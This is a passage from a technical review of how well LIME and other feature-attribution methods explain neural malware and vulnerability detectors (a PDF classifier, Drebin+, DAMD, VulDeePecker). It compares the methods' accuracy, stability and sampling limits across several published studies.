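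LIME's settings may have differed too. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 samples, cosine similarity as the proximity measure and the L1 penalty used in Lasso. Guo and colleagues also used 500 samples but report no other settings. If they used the public package's version for tables with its default settings, LIME could have missed some binary features. The package separates values into bins at the quartiles, and if more than three quarters of the files have a 1 in some column, all three quartiles are 1. Zeros and ones can then land in the same bin, so LIME can't distinguish them. I don't know whether this happened, but a problem of this kind could bring LIME down to the level of random selection even if the linear surrogate is not at fault.

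Finally, the networks differed. The second team's MLP had two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. In a separate experiment, Warnecke and colleagues trained copies of their PDF network, with one to three hidden layers, on the original's predictions. When they explained the networks with LRP, the top ten features of the copies and the original overlapped by only about 0.55. Because LRP has no sampling noise, this shows that networks that behave similarly can still rely on rather different features. Such differences could easily change which features LIME highlights, but they are a less convincing reason for the methods' ranking to reverse.

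Later papers repeated both conclusions. The 2021 survey *Towards interpreting ML-based automated malware detection models* repeated that LEMNA approximates the decision boundary correctly and therefore gives more trustworthy explanations than LIME. Bhusal and colleagues wrote that LEMNA may do worse than LIME and SHAP in security. Neither claim comes with new measurements of the PDF classifier.

*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) offers separate evidence from Android malware, measuring how consistent explanations were across similar classifiers. LIME was the most consistent of five methods on four of the five malware-detection datasets, and LEMNA was the least consistent, averaging below 0.4. On PDF data, however, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), who used standardized features instead of binary ones, found LEMNA more stable than LIME.

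The 2020 result seems the better guide to what LIME can do on this classifier, because a faulty setup can easily make a working method look random, but it is hard to see how it could make a useless method perform close to IG. LEMNA's poor result in 2020 deserves more caution because it comes from a re-implementation by people who did not design the method.

### Removing features can create impossible files

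Descriptive accuracy has a weakness that affects every method in the table. Setting features to zero may produce a file unlike any in the network's training data. The score might then fall because the network depended on those features, or because it handles unfamiliar inputs unpredictably. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes this ambiguity as the motive for a different kind of test, and Warnecke acknowledges it as a possible limitation of removal tests.

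The PDF features show how this can happen. These are some of the features that IG ranked highest in the 2020 study, with the share of files that contain them:

| Feature | Harmless files | Malicious files | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fonts | 98.4% | 20.8% | harmless |
| "JavaScript" markers | 6.0% | 88.0% | malicious |
| "JS" markers | 5.2% | 83.4% | malicious |
| Average page position | 100% | 100% | malicious |

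Every file has an average page position, so this feature was always 1 during training and cannot help separate the classes. The network can still have large weights on it, which act like a constant added to its calculations. Setting the feature to zero removes that constant and may change the score greatly. An explanation that ranks the feature highly may be faithful to the network, but it gives an analyst no information about the file.

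The two JavaScript features cause a different problem because they usually occur together. If LIME removes each one independently with probability one half, half of the perturbed samples will contain exactly one of them. Such files were rare in the network's training data, but LIME still fits its explanation to the network's predictions for them.

The best-known remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers explain every file, remove the top-ranked features from each, train a new network on the altered data and measure its test accuracy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that removing the features a good explanation method ranks highest should reduce accuracy considerably more than removing random ones. The reverse version keeps only the top-ranked features and tests whether a new network can still learn from them. In both versions, the network is tested on the same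 kind of altered input it was trained on.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests but notes that it takes a lot of computation, because every point on the curve requires training a new network. That would hardly matter for a small MLP with 135 inputs. *GANMEX* (2020) raises the more serious objection that ROAR measures these new networks, so its results are better evidence of which features in the dataset are informative than of which ones the original network used. Suppose the original network relied entirely on "JavaScript" markers. If an explanation correctly identified them and ROAR removed them, the new network could learn to use "JS" markers instead. Accuracy would barely fall, and the correct explanation would look poor.

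Retraining can also leak information about the class. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how this can happen when features are removed by setting them to a fixed value, such as zero. For example, the explanations of harmless files might all rank the number of fonts first, while those of malicious files rank JavaScript first. After removal, no harmless file has a font count, but about a fifth of the malicious files still do. The new network can learn that fonts are a sign of malware. This is the opposite of the truth, but it improves the network's accuracy.

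*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) finds a similar leak in image data. ROAR removes the features that count most strongly towards a class but leaves those that count strongly against it, and these can reveal the object's outline. The paper instead ranks features by absolute value, so that both kinds are removed. This reduced accuracy to 6% below the level for random removal. Other researchers have tried to solve the problem with better replacement values.

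None of these tests can fully separate what a network uses from what the data contain. I think this objection matters less for comparing LIME with LEMNA than for deciding whether an explanation is correct for real PDF files. Both methods learn from samples with features switched off, and the test then switches features off for both.

### Making LIME's explanations repeatable

Stability is easier to improve. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies the random sampling step as the main source of LIME's instability, which *Regional Explanations* still listed among LIME's limitations in 2026. The simplest remedy, suggested in *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), is to fix the seed of the random number generator so that the same file always produces the same list. But this only hides the uncertainty, since another seed would have given another list.

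One deterministic version of LIME avoids random samples by using nearby examples from the training data. *OptiLIME* points out that this version may approximate the model badly where training examples are sparse. It also requires the training data, which someone auditing a closed system usually doesn't have. *ITL-LIME* (2025) instead borrows real examples from a related dataset when the original dataset is small.

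A more direct solution is to draw enough samples. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, devised a way to decide how many that is. When LIME uses Lasso, it adds features to the surrogate one at a time, each time choosing the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the model's output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. S-LIME checks whether the leading candidate would probably win again with new samples. If the two best candidates have correlations c₁ and c₂, it accepts the first only when

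c₁ − c₂ > Z √(2s²/n)

where n is the number of samples, s² is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, and Z sets the confidence level (1.645 for 95%). The factor of 2 is there because both the current run and the imagined repeat are noisy. If the gap is too small, S-LIME increases the number of samples to

n′ = n (Z/Zₚ)²

where Zₚ is the value of Z that the current gap would satisfy. If 1,000 samples give a Zₚ of 0.5, for example, S-LIME asks for about 10,800.

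Zhou and colleagues first explained a random forest trained on breast-cancer data with 30 features. They ran ordinary LIME 100 times on one patient, with 1,000 samples per run, and only three features appeared in the top five every time. They then measured agreement across 20 runs with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two runs share by the number that appear in either. For lists of one to five features, LIME's average agreement ranged from 0.59 to 1.0. S-LIME, with up to 10,000 samples, averaged 0.85 to 1.0.

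The gain was larger on an LSTM that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records, where LIME has to rank 600 components. Agreement rose from 0.17–0.37 to 0.78–1.0, with up to 100,000 samples. LIME's overlap of 0.446 on PDF files corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.29, so it was about as unstable there as on the LSTM before the gain.

These experiments don't compare S-LIME with ordinary LIME at the same number of samples, so most of the gain may come from using more samples. S-LIME's own contribution is to determine when there are enough. If two features matter equally, it can reach its sample limit without separating them, and the instability then reflects a real tie.

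*GLIME* (2023) is designed to make better use of each sample. It builds the proximity weighting into the sampling, so it draws nearby samples more often instead of drawing distant ones and then giving them tiny weights.

Suppose an input has 30 components, each sample switches each component off with probability one half, and every missing component halves the sample's weight. Then 1,000 weighted samples carry roughly as much information as 42 equally weighted ones. Keeping each component with probability two thirds and weighting all samples equally produces the same neighbourhood, but all 1,000 samples count fully. The estimate has the same target, with about a fifth of the noise.

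I know of no test of these methods on the PDF classifier, but more samples would almost certainly have helped. Using 5,000 samples instead of 500 would cut the sampling error to about a third, so the stability of 0.446 is partly due to the sample size.

### Which method to use

Warnecke and colleagues recommend IG or LRP to anyone who has access to the network's parameters. Averaged over all four systems, the area for descriptive accuracy was 0.431 for IG, 0.454 for LRP, 0.582 for LIME, 0.600 for gradients and 0.823 for KernelSHAP. LIME slightly outperformed plain gradients, so white-box access alone doesn't guarantee a better explanation. On the PDF classifier, LIME's accuracy was not far behind that of IG, and the stronger reasons to use IG are that it is faster and gives the same answer every time.

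They recommend LIME when the analyst has no access to the model's parameters, and Warnecke repeated this advice in 2024. The advice is reasonable given their evidence, but they compared LIME with only two other black-box methods, and all the results for LIME and LEMNA come from runs with 500 samples. They also advise against using any perturbation-based method in security unless the analyst has another way to handle the files that the method cannot explain.

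Their alternative for a closed system is to train a copy of the network from its answers to many queries, then apply a white-box method to the copy. This gives repeatable explanations, but it assumes unlimited queries to the system. The explanations also describe the copy rather than the original, and for PDF files the copies shared only five or six of their top ten features with the original. LIME's explanations are noisier, but they describe the network that made the decision.

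## Android malware: very long inputs and explanations that come out empty

The PDF classifier describes every file with the same 135 features, few enough for LIME to rank fairly well. Android malware detectors are a harder test. Warnecke and colleagues ran the same six explanation methods on two of them, Drebin+ and DAMD. LIME did moderately well on Drebin+ and failed almost completely on DAMD. It also had trouble explaining why either detector classified an app as harmless.

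### The two detectors

Drebin+ is an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. Its features are yes-or-no facts about an app, such as whether it requests permission to send text messages or whether its code contains a certain network address. The paper reports thousands of features, and Warnecke later wrote of hundreds of thousands, but each app has only a small fraction of them. The network trained on three quarters of 129,013 apps and classified 98.0% of the rest correctly. Because about 96% of the apps are harmless, recall is a better measure than accuracy, and it was 92.4%.

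DAMD is a CNN that works on an app's bytecode. McLaughlin, Martinez del Rincon and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Android Malware Detection*, designed it to learn from the raw sequence of opcodes, the codes that name each instruction's operation, so nobody has to choose features by hand. Warnecke and colleagues trained their copy on 863 harmless and 1,260 malicious apps, and it reached 94.9% accuracy. Inputs ranged from about 50 instructions to more than 500,000, and each instruction is one component for LIME to switch off.

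### Why harmless apps get empty explanations

Suppose a detector flags an app only if it can both send text messages and read the phone's identity. A malicious app has these two permissions and eight other features. If LIME removes each feature with probability one half, both permissions remain in a quarter of the perturbed samples, and the detector labels the other three quarters harmless. Because the samples include both labels, the surrogate can learn which features matter. If all samples are weighted equally, it gives each of the two permissions a coefficient of about 0.5 and the other features coefficients near zero.

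With this detector, LIME gives an empty explanation for a harmless app that can send text messages but cannot read the phone's identity. Removing features never adds the missing permission, so the detector labels all 500 samples harmless. A surrogate that ignores every feature and always predicts "harmless" fits these labels perfectly, and all its coefficients are zero. Extra samples would not help, because they would have the same label. The detector labels the app harmless because the permission is missing. LIME can't reveal this by switching components off, just as it can't reveal the role of missing JavaScript in a PDF file.

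Real detectors are less clear-cut because some features count towards "harmless", and removing them can change the prediction. For one harmless app, plain gradients picked out the touchscreen, the launcher entry and the internet permission, while KernelSHAP returned only zeros. Even the gradient explanation reveals little about the app, since these features are also common in malware, and Warnecke and colleagues consider the combination an artifact of the dataset. Finding such an artifact is more useful to a developer who wants to fix the detector than to an analyst.

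In DAMD, the evidence of malice is a specific sequence of instructions. Warnecke notes that random changes are extremely unlikely to create one.

To see how common the problem is, Warnecke and colleagues counted the apps for which at least 5% of the perturbed samples changed class, their minimum for a usable explanation:

| | Harmless apps that pass | Malicious apps that pass | All apps that fail |
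|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 31% | 97.1% | 66.3% |
| DAMD | 5.9% | 94.8% | 44.9% |

The paper gives three different figures for harmless apps in Drebin+ (24.2%, 31% and 32.6%), but only 31% matches the total. It also gives two figures for DAMD, 2.8% and 5.9%. DAMD has the lower overall failure rate only because most of the apps in its dataset are malicious.

The 5% rule is only a rough guide, and it sets no upper limit. If the classifier labels almost every perturbed sample of a malicious app as harmless, the labels again barely vary, and the regression has just as little to fit.

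Analysts mostly investigate alarms, so they may seldom need an explanation of a harmless verdict. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023), a framework for explaining security classifiers, explains only the samples that the classifier flags. But a detector also gives a harmless verdict when it misses malware. Drebin+ missed 7.6% of the malicious test apps, and a developer who wants to know why it missed one of them needs an explanation of a harmless verdict, the kind that most often comes out empty.

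### How LIME did on each detector

The table shows the area under the descriptive accuracy curve (lower is better), the overlap between repeated runs, and the seconds per app on an ordinary processor. The overlap covers the top ten features for Drebin+ and the top 50 instructions for DAMD.

| Method | Drebin+ accuracy | Drebin+ stability | Drebin+ seconds | DAMD accuracy | DAMD stability | DAMD seconds |
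|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.480 | 0.031 | 0.919 | 0.040 | 0.74 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.421 | 4.6 | 0.983 | 0.016 | 690 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.891 | 0.257 | 9.1 | 0.966 | 0.007 | 4.5 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 0.858 | 1.0 | 0.011 |
| IG | 0.446 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.499 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 0.504 | 1.0 | 0.013 |

LIME was the best black-box method on Drebin+, but clearly worse than the white-box methods. It was slightly more stable there than on PDF files, despite the much longer feature list, probably because it only has to rank the features an app has.

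LIME's accuracy on Drebin+ also suggests that fewer of its explanations were empty than the 5% rule implies. If 66% of them had been useless, and removing useless features had left the score near 1, the average area would have been at least about 0.66, but it was 0.580. The average may cover a different mix of apps, or removing dozens of features in almost any order may lower the score, though KernelSHAP's 0.891 makes the second possibility less likely. The simplest reading is that many explanations below the 5% mark still identified features that mattered.

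LIME performed poorly on DAMD. Removing the instructions it ranked highest barely changed the network's output, and two runs on the same app shared on average only two of their top 50 instructions. Even that average may overstate LIME's consistency, because two runs on an app with only 50 instructions always share all of them.

IG and LRP were the only methods whose top-ranked instructions substantially affected DAMD's output. IG's 0.499 may be close to the best possible result. About 41% of the apps are harmless, and if their scores hardly fall no matter which instructions one removes, no method can bring the average much below 0.4. Plain gradients, at 0.858, were not much better than LIME.

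The successful explanations were also short enough to read. In one app from the GoldDream malware family, only 14 instructions had a relevance above 0.2 under LRP, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 2,048 under LEMNA. The relevant instructions belong to a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls and stores their details before the malware sends them to a server. IG and LRP found the same sequence in every member of the family.

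The run times make LIME look faster than it is, because they cover the regression but not creating the perturbed samples or running the detector on them. On DAMD, computing one gradient takes 0.011 seconds and requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. If the forward pass takes half of that time, 500 forward passes would add almost three seconds, several times the 0.74 seconds in the table. IG takes about as long as LIME's regression alone, and its run time doesn't leave out any comparable step.

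### 500 samples for half a million instructions

He and colleagues show a LIME explanation of a DAMD app with 28,245 instructions, each needing its own coefficient. With 500 samples, Lasso can find the instructions that matter only if there are few of them and the samples contain enough evidence to identify them.

Whether they do depends on how LIME removes instructions. Suppose, as an idealised case, that DAMD flags this app because of a single run of eight instructions, and that removing any one of them makes the app look harmless. If LIME removes each instruction with probability one half, the run stays intact in one sample out of 256, or about two out of 500. A quarter of the other instructions, roughly 7,000, will also be present in both of those samples, so a linear surrogate can barely distinguish them from the eight that matter.

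Each further sample that keeps the whole run halves the number of candidates. About 15 such samples would leave hardly any false candidates, and LIME would have to draw about 3,800 samples in total to get them. For an app with 520,000 instructions, the total rises only to about 4,900. The length of the run matters far more. If the network needs 13 particular instructions instead of eight, LIME needs more than 120,000 samples even for the shorter app.

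The original LIME paper's sampling method does better here. It varies how many components it keeps, so some samples lose almost nothing, and the run of eight instructions stays intact in about one sample out of nine. Those samples also keep most of the other instructions, so each sample is less informative, but there are about 56 of them. Only about 80 irrelevant instructions would be present in all 56, compared with 7,000 before, and drawing 1,000 samples would eliminate nearly all of them.

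Warnecke and colleagues say only that their version of LIME sets entries to zero at random. If it removed about half the instructions each time, that may have hurt LIME as much as the small number of samples did. These figures are optimistic, because a real network responds to many patterns with varying strength. But they suggest that a long input alone does not make LIME fail, and that 500 samples were too few to test it fairly on bytecode.

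### Possible remedies

Grouping instructions into larger components is the most promising change. He and colleagues point out that single opcodes are too small to be a unit of malicious behaviour. In their example, LIME's ten top opcodes lie scattered through the code and tell an analyst very little. (If they kept the LIME package's default for text, it removed all copies of an opcode together. LIME then ranked kinds of instruction instead of places in the code, and scattered highlights were unavoidable.)

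They therefore use whole functions as components for malware. This reduces the number of surrogate coefficients to estimate and keeps patterns intact. A run of eight instructions inside one function stays whole in half the samples, compared with one in 256 when each instruction is a separate component. However, the explanation can identify only functions, not the instructions inside them.

The framework also replaces functions with code from harmless apps instead of blanking them out, which should make the perturbed samples look more like real software. This can't help explain why an app was classified as harmless, because swapping harmless code into a harmless app gives the detector no evidence for a different verdict. Code from malicious apps might change the verdict, but the explanation would then depend heavily on which malware the code came from.

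He and colleagues tested these ideas on DAMD and two other detectors, one for Windows malware and one for vulnerable code. They combined six explanation methods, including LIME, and gave more weight to those whose top-ranked components lowered the detector's score most when replaced. The combination was 10% to 17% more faithful than the method they compared it with. They also retrained the detectors to make them easier to explain, which improved their measure of interpretability by 21% to 82%. These figures describe the combined explainer and the retrained detectors, so they don't show how much grouping or realistic replacements would help LIME alone. Retraining also doesn't help an outside auditor, who has to explain the detector as it is.

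Drawing more samples is simpler, but it seems no one has published a test of this on DAMD. More samples would reduce the noise for malicious apps but would not help with a harmless app whose samples all get the same score.

Another option for harmless apps is to add absent features as well as remove present ones. If adding the permission to send text messages makes an app look malicious, the surrogate can count the permission's absence towards "harmless". With hundreds of thousands of possible features, however, LIME would need a way to choose which ones to add.

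For closed systems, Warnecke and colleagues propose training a copy of the network and explaining the copy instead. When they tested this on Drebin+, explanations of the copies and of the original shared about 70% of their top ten features, more than for PDF files. Two runs of LIME share only 48%, so the copy is probably the better choice for this detector if the user can send the detector enough queries.

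### Later comparisons on Android apps

Most later studies have applied LIME to tables of selected features, which is much easier than applying it to raw bytecode. The most detailed is *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, which describes each app by 295 features: 259 function calls, 33 permissions and 3 intents (messages through which apps request actions). It compares five black-box explanation methods, mainly on random forests, using five malware collections of 1,260 to 9,133 apps each, together with 10,000 harmless apps.

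To measure effectiveness, the researchers flipped the features that each method ranked highest and counted how often the predicted class changed. LIME did best overall. On the smallest collection, flipping its top five features changed the prediction for 71% of the apps, and flipping more of its top features changed nearly all predictions. LIME also came first when the researchers replaced the random forest with each of three other kinds of classifier, including an MLP. It took between 0.5 and 1.6 seconds per app, while two methods that produce rules instead of rankings often took more than a minute.

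The study also asked whether apps from the same malware family get similar explanations. Here the classifier's task was to name the family. For one collection with 36 families, the table shows the average overlap between top-five lists:

| Method | Same family | Different families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.840 | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| SHAP | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.354 |
| LEMNA | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.144 |

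LIME's large lead and the effectiveness results together make a good case for LIME on short feature lists. High overlap within families would be weaker evidence by itself, since a method could achieve it by listing whatever features the family has in common. The results provide less evidence about harmless verdicts. This version of LIME can add features as well as remove them, because it sets them to random values, but the detailed breakdown of important features covers only malware.

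The five methods seldom agreed. Their average overlap was below 0.3, even when they explained the same prediction. An analyst who switches methods will therefore usually see a different explanation.

LIME's lead is less clear in other comparisons. *Why an Android App is Classified as Malware?* (2020) found that LIME gave better explanations than the original Drebin system in all but two malware families, but the paper's own method, XMal, did better than both. *Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection* (Yu, 2024) tested LIME, SHAP and two other methods on four kinds of classifier. LIME had the highest consistency rate, at 69.94%, and SHAP had the highest soundness rate, at 97.41%.

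*XAI and Android Malware Models* (2024) used LIME to compare classifiers. The explanations for an MLP and a support vector machine were the most alike, and those for a random forest stood out as different. The comparison relied on inspecting individual apps and did not measure whether LIME described any of the classifiers correctly.

Some researchers doubt that general-purpose explainers suit malware detection at all. *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?* (2021) raised this concern about LIME and similar methods, and *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026), judging by its title, raises a similar one about LIME's closest relative. The Android evidence supports a narrower doubt about LIME on raw bytecode. LIME works well on a few hundred selected features, but its only measured results on raw bytecode in these comparisons come from 500 samples,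 with every instruction treated as a separate component.

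## Vulnerable source code: a recurrent network that LIME explains comparatively well

LIME did as well as the best white-box method on VulDeePecker, the last of the four systems that Warnecke and colleagues tested. VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in C and C++ source code. It is a recurrent network, the kind that Guo and colleagues expected LIME to explain badly, but its inputs have only 50 tokens, whereas an Android app can have half a million instructions.

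### The detector and its data

Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) built *VulDeePecker* to learn the signs of a flaw from examples, so that experts would not have to write rules by hand. It examines short snippets, called code gadgets, rather than whole functions, because an analyst would still have to search a whole function for the flaw. To build a gadget, it starts from a call to a library function, such as one that copies memory, and collects the lines connected with the call's arguments, even if they are far apart in the program. The network is a bidirectional LSTM because statements before and after a call may both matter. In three real software products, VulDeePecker found four flaws that the vendors had fixed without announcing them.

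A preprocessing step replaces names and constants in each snippet with placeholders such as VAR0, FUN0 and INT0. Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt the system with 300 LSTM cells, represented each token by 200 numbers, and cut or padded every snippet to 50 tokens. They used the buffer-error part of the data, which has 39,757 snippets, 10,444 of them vulnerable.

The network classified 90.8% of the test snippets correctly. Calling every snippet safe would give about 74% accuracy, so precision (0.837) and recall (0.802) are more informative. The network missed about a fifth of the vulnerable snippets, and about one in six of its alarms was false.

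### LIME level with Integrated Gradients

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (area, lower is better) | Sparsity (area, higher is sparser) | Stability | Seconds per snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.745 | 0.446 | 0.030 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 6.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.440 | 5.0 |
| Gradients | 0.856 | 0.816 | 1.0 | 0.0008 |
| IG | 0.574 | 0.839 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
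| LRP | 0.625 | 0.827 | 1.0 | 0.029 |

The difference between LIME and IG is too small to matter. LIME did clearly better than LEMNA, whose fused lasso is meant for this kind of sequence, and far better than plain gradients, which use the network's parameters. At least for this network, this contradicts the 2018 claim that methods like LIME do not support recurrent networks well.

LIME does less well in the other columns. Its average absolute relevance score was 0.26, compared with 0.16 for IG, so its explanations contain more clutter. Its stability of 0.446 is the same as on PDF files but less impressive here, because two random choices of ten tokens out of 50 would overlap by 0.2 on average, compared with 0.07 for the 135 PDF features. The time listed for LIME leaves out the 500 runs of the network, which probably bring the total close to IG's.

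An explanation can be both accurate and unstable if neighbouring tokens carry similar information. Suppose a function's name, the bracket after it and its first argument each indicate to the network that a certain call is present. LIME may rank any of them first, and removing any of them may lower the score by a similar amount. Warnecke and colleagues observed that IG mostly gives adjacent tokens similar relevance, but they did not test whether this causes LIME's instability.

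Only 7.1% of the snippets had an empty explanation by the 5% rule. The rate was just 9.5% even among safe snippets, so blanking out tokens can evidently make safe code look vulnerable. On the two Android detectors, the rate for harmless apps was 69% or more.

### Why LIME may do well here

The short input is one likely reason LIME does comparatively well here. With 500 samples and 50 tokens, LIME has ten samples per token. It had fewer than four per feature on PDF files, 2.5 per byte on function starts, and one for every 56 instructions in the DAMD app described earlier. This is an inference, since Warnecke and colleagues did not vary the number of samples or the length of the snippets.

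Even 50 tokens have too many combinations to test them all. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) notes that exact Shapley values require running the model on every subset of the input, which for 50 tokens means about a quadrillion runs. The short input can't fully explain why LIME did comparatively well, because LEMNA did much worse with the same tokens and number of samples.

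The task may also suit a linear surrogate. Warnecke trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on overlapping groups of three tokens from the same data. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, it found 96.1% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker found 81.8% with 18 times as many parameters. A detector can therefore do well on this dataset without using the order of tokens over longer distances.

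This doesn't prove that the LSTM ignores that order. But if the LSTM mostly adds up evidence from short groups of tokens, LIME's linear surrogate should approximate it fairly well. In that case, LIME's good score would not carry over to recurrent networks that depend on long-range order.

### Two explanations of one buffer overflow

In one vulnerable snippet, the program reserves space for 50 wide characters in a buffer called `data`. A harmless call to `wmemset` fills a second buffer, `source`, with 99 copies of the letter C. The overflow happens when `memmove` then copies 100 characters from `source` into `data`.

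VulDeePecker flags the snippet as vulnerable. IG attributes this to `wmemset`, while LIME attributes it to `memmove` and counts `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. Warnecke also reports LRP's explanation, which matches LIME's on both calls. LRP uses no random sampling, so LIME's result is probably not just noise. But in another snippet, which copies text with `strcpy`, LRP counts two variables as evidence for a vulnerability, while LIME counts them as evidence against one.

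LIME and IG can disagree sharply and still have equal scores because the score is an average over many snippets and over the removal of up to 40 tokens, so each method may do better on different snippets. The test also uses only the ranking of tokens by relevance and ignores the size of their relevance scores.

The two methods also measure different things. LIME compares inputs in which each token is either present or blank. IG follows a path along which all the tokens are partly present, although no real program has half a token. Let w and m stand for how far `wmemset` and `memmove` are present, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the detector's score is

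f(w, m) = m × (1 − 0.1w − 1.2w(1 − w))

The score is 0.9 with both calls, 1.0 with `memmove` alone, and 0 without `memmove`. LIME with equal weights gives `wmemset` a coefficient of −0.05, while IG, starting from a blank input, gives it +0.15. IG's value is positive because the score first falls and then recovers as w grows, and the recovery counts for more since m is larger by then. Both calculations are correct, but only LIME's sign matches the effect of deleting `wmemset` from the full snippet.

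One more query on the real snippet would show whether blanking out `wmemset` raises or lowers the score. Warnecke and colleagues use this example to introduce descriptive accuracy but give no result for it.

A programmer would probably prefer LIME's answer because `memmove` causes the overflow, but that doesn't make it more faithful to the network. The network cannot have detected that 100 characters don't fit into a space for 50, because preprocessing replaces both numbers with INT0 and uses VAR0 for `data` in some lines and `source` in others. The cut to 50 tokens also removes most of the line that reserves the smaller buffer.

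### A faithful explanation can miss the flaw

If a detector relies on something other than the flaw, a faithful explanation will show this. Warnecke collected the ten most relevant tokens of every training snippet and counted how often each token appeared among them. An opening bracket appeared in 61.1% of cases, an asterisk in 47.2% and a comma in 26.0%. The thesis concludes that VulDeePecker relies on artifacts of the dataset.

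The counts alone are weak evidence because brackets are very common in C code. If a 50-token snippet contains four opening brackets, ten tokens chosen at random will include at least one of them about 60% of the time.

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Beyond Fidelity*. They took vulnerable snippets that their detectors had flagged correctly and repaired them by hand in ways that did not occur in the training data. For example, where the usual repair enlarges the buffer the program copies from, they copied fewer characters. Their version of VulDeePecker classified only 14% of the repaired snippets as safe, apparently because it had learned to recognize the usual repairs rather than what makes the code dangerous.

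The same study compared LIME with four other explanation methods on three recurrent detectors: VulDeePecker, the related system SySeVR, and TokenLSTM, which reads whole functions. It measured fidelity as the average drop in the predicted probability of a vulnerability after changes to the top-ranked tokens. It also measured coverage, which is how many tokens from the lines a repair would change were among those top-ranked tokens. The table gives fidelity and then coverage for the top seven tokens on SARD, a public collection of test programs. Higher is better for both.

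| Method | TokenLSTM | SySeVR | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.65 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.21 | 0.65 / 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.57 / 0.23 | 0.64 / 0.24 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.65 / 0.19 | 0.62 / 0.23 |
| LRP | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.69 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.23 |
| DeepLift | 0.38 / 0.22 | 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.46 / 0.11 |
| Random tokens | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| Best possible coverage | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

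LIME had the highest fidelity on two of the three detectors and was close to the top on the third. On vulnerable functions from real projects, it came first on VulDeePecker (0.39, against 0.29 for the runner-up) and SySeVR, and tied for first on TokenLSTM. This is good independent support for the 2020 result, though the comparison did not include IG.

LIME was much worse at finding the lines to repair. On VulDeePecker, its coverage was 0.23, compared with 0.18 for random tokens and a maximum possible coverage of 0.83. On the real functions, it did no better than chance. None of the other methods came close to the maximum either.

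Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is an unsuitable measure for vulnerability detection and that perturbation-based explanation methods don't apply to it. The first conclusion is right if the goal is to locate flaws. But if a detector relies on a bracket, the correct explanation of its prediction is the bracket. A developer deciding whether to trust the detector needs to see that, even though it doesn't help a programmer repair the code.

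Another of their experiments suggests that the detectors cause part of the problem. They retrained TokenLSTM on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that differed mainly in the repaired lines. On the types of flaw they tested, LIME's coverage rose from 0.18 to 0.23 and SHAP's from 0.21 to 0.34, although the explanation methods had not changed. Coverage remained low even though masking the lines to repair lowered the retrained network's score by 0.59 on average. Masking LIME's top seven tokens lowered it by 0.53, and most of these tokens probably lay in other lines. The network seems to need evidence from several places at once, so a short list of tokens can be faithful to the network and still leave out most of the flaw.

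### Transformers and language models

Newer detectors have the same weakness. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, tested three transformers, CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5. They explained them with attention scores, IG and a version of LRP for transformers, but not with LIME. For each correctly flagged function, they compared the relevance rₗ of each line, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a label gₗ that is 1 for flawed lines and 0 for all others:

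alignment = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

A value of 1 means all the relevance lies on the flawed lines. LineVul and CodeT5 detected vulnerable functions very well when trained and tested on the same dataset, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.91 and 0.93. But their alignment was only about 0.08 to 0.12 under every explanation method.

These values are hard to interpret without a score for random relevance. Suppose the one flawed line in a 50-line function has relevance 1 and every other line has 0.2. The flawed line ranks first, but the alignment is 1/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 0.09.

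One of the individual cases is more convincing. CodeBERT correctly flagged a function in which `strcpy` could overflow a buffer, but the explanation gave high relevance to a later call to `memcpy`. Among 10,018 vulnerable functions in its training set, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability.

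Large language models can also explain their decisions in prose. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies commonly report invented or misleading justifications. Some recent models do much better. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human graders gave Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations an average of 1.94 out of 2. GPT-4.1 Mini, the lowest-scoring of the four models, averaged 1.84.

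Such grades measure whether an explanation is correct about the code, not whether the reasons it gives produced the model's answer (its fidelity). A programmer repairing the code may reasonably prefer a good prose explanation to a LIME ranking, but someone auditing the detector needs to know which parts of the input affect its output.

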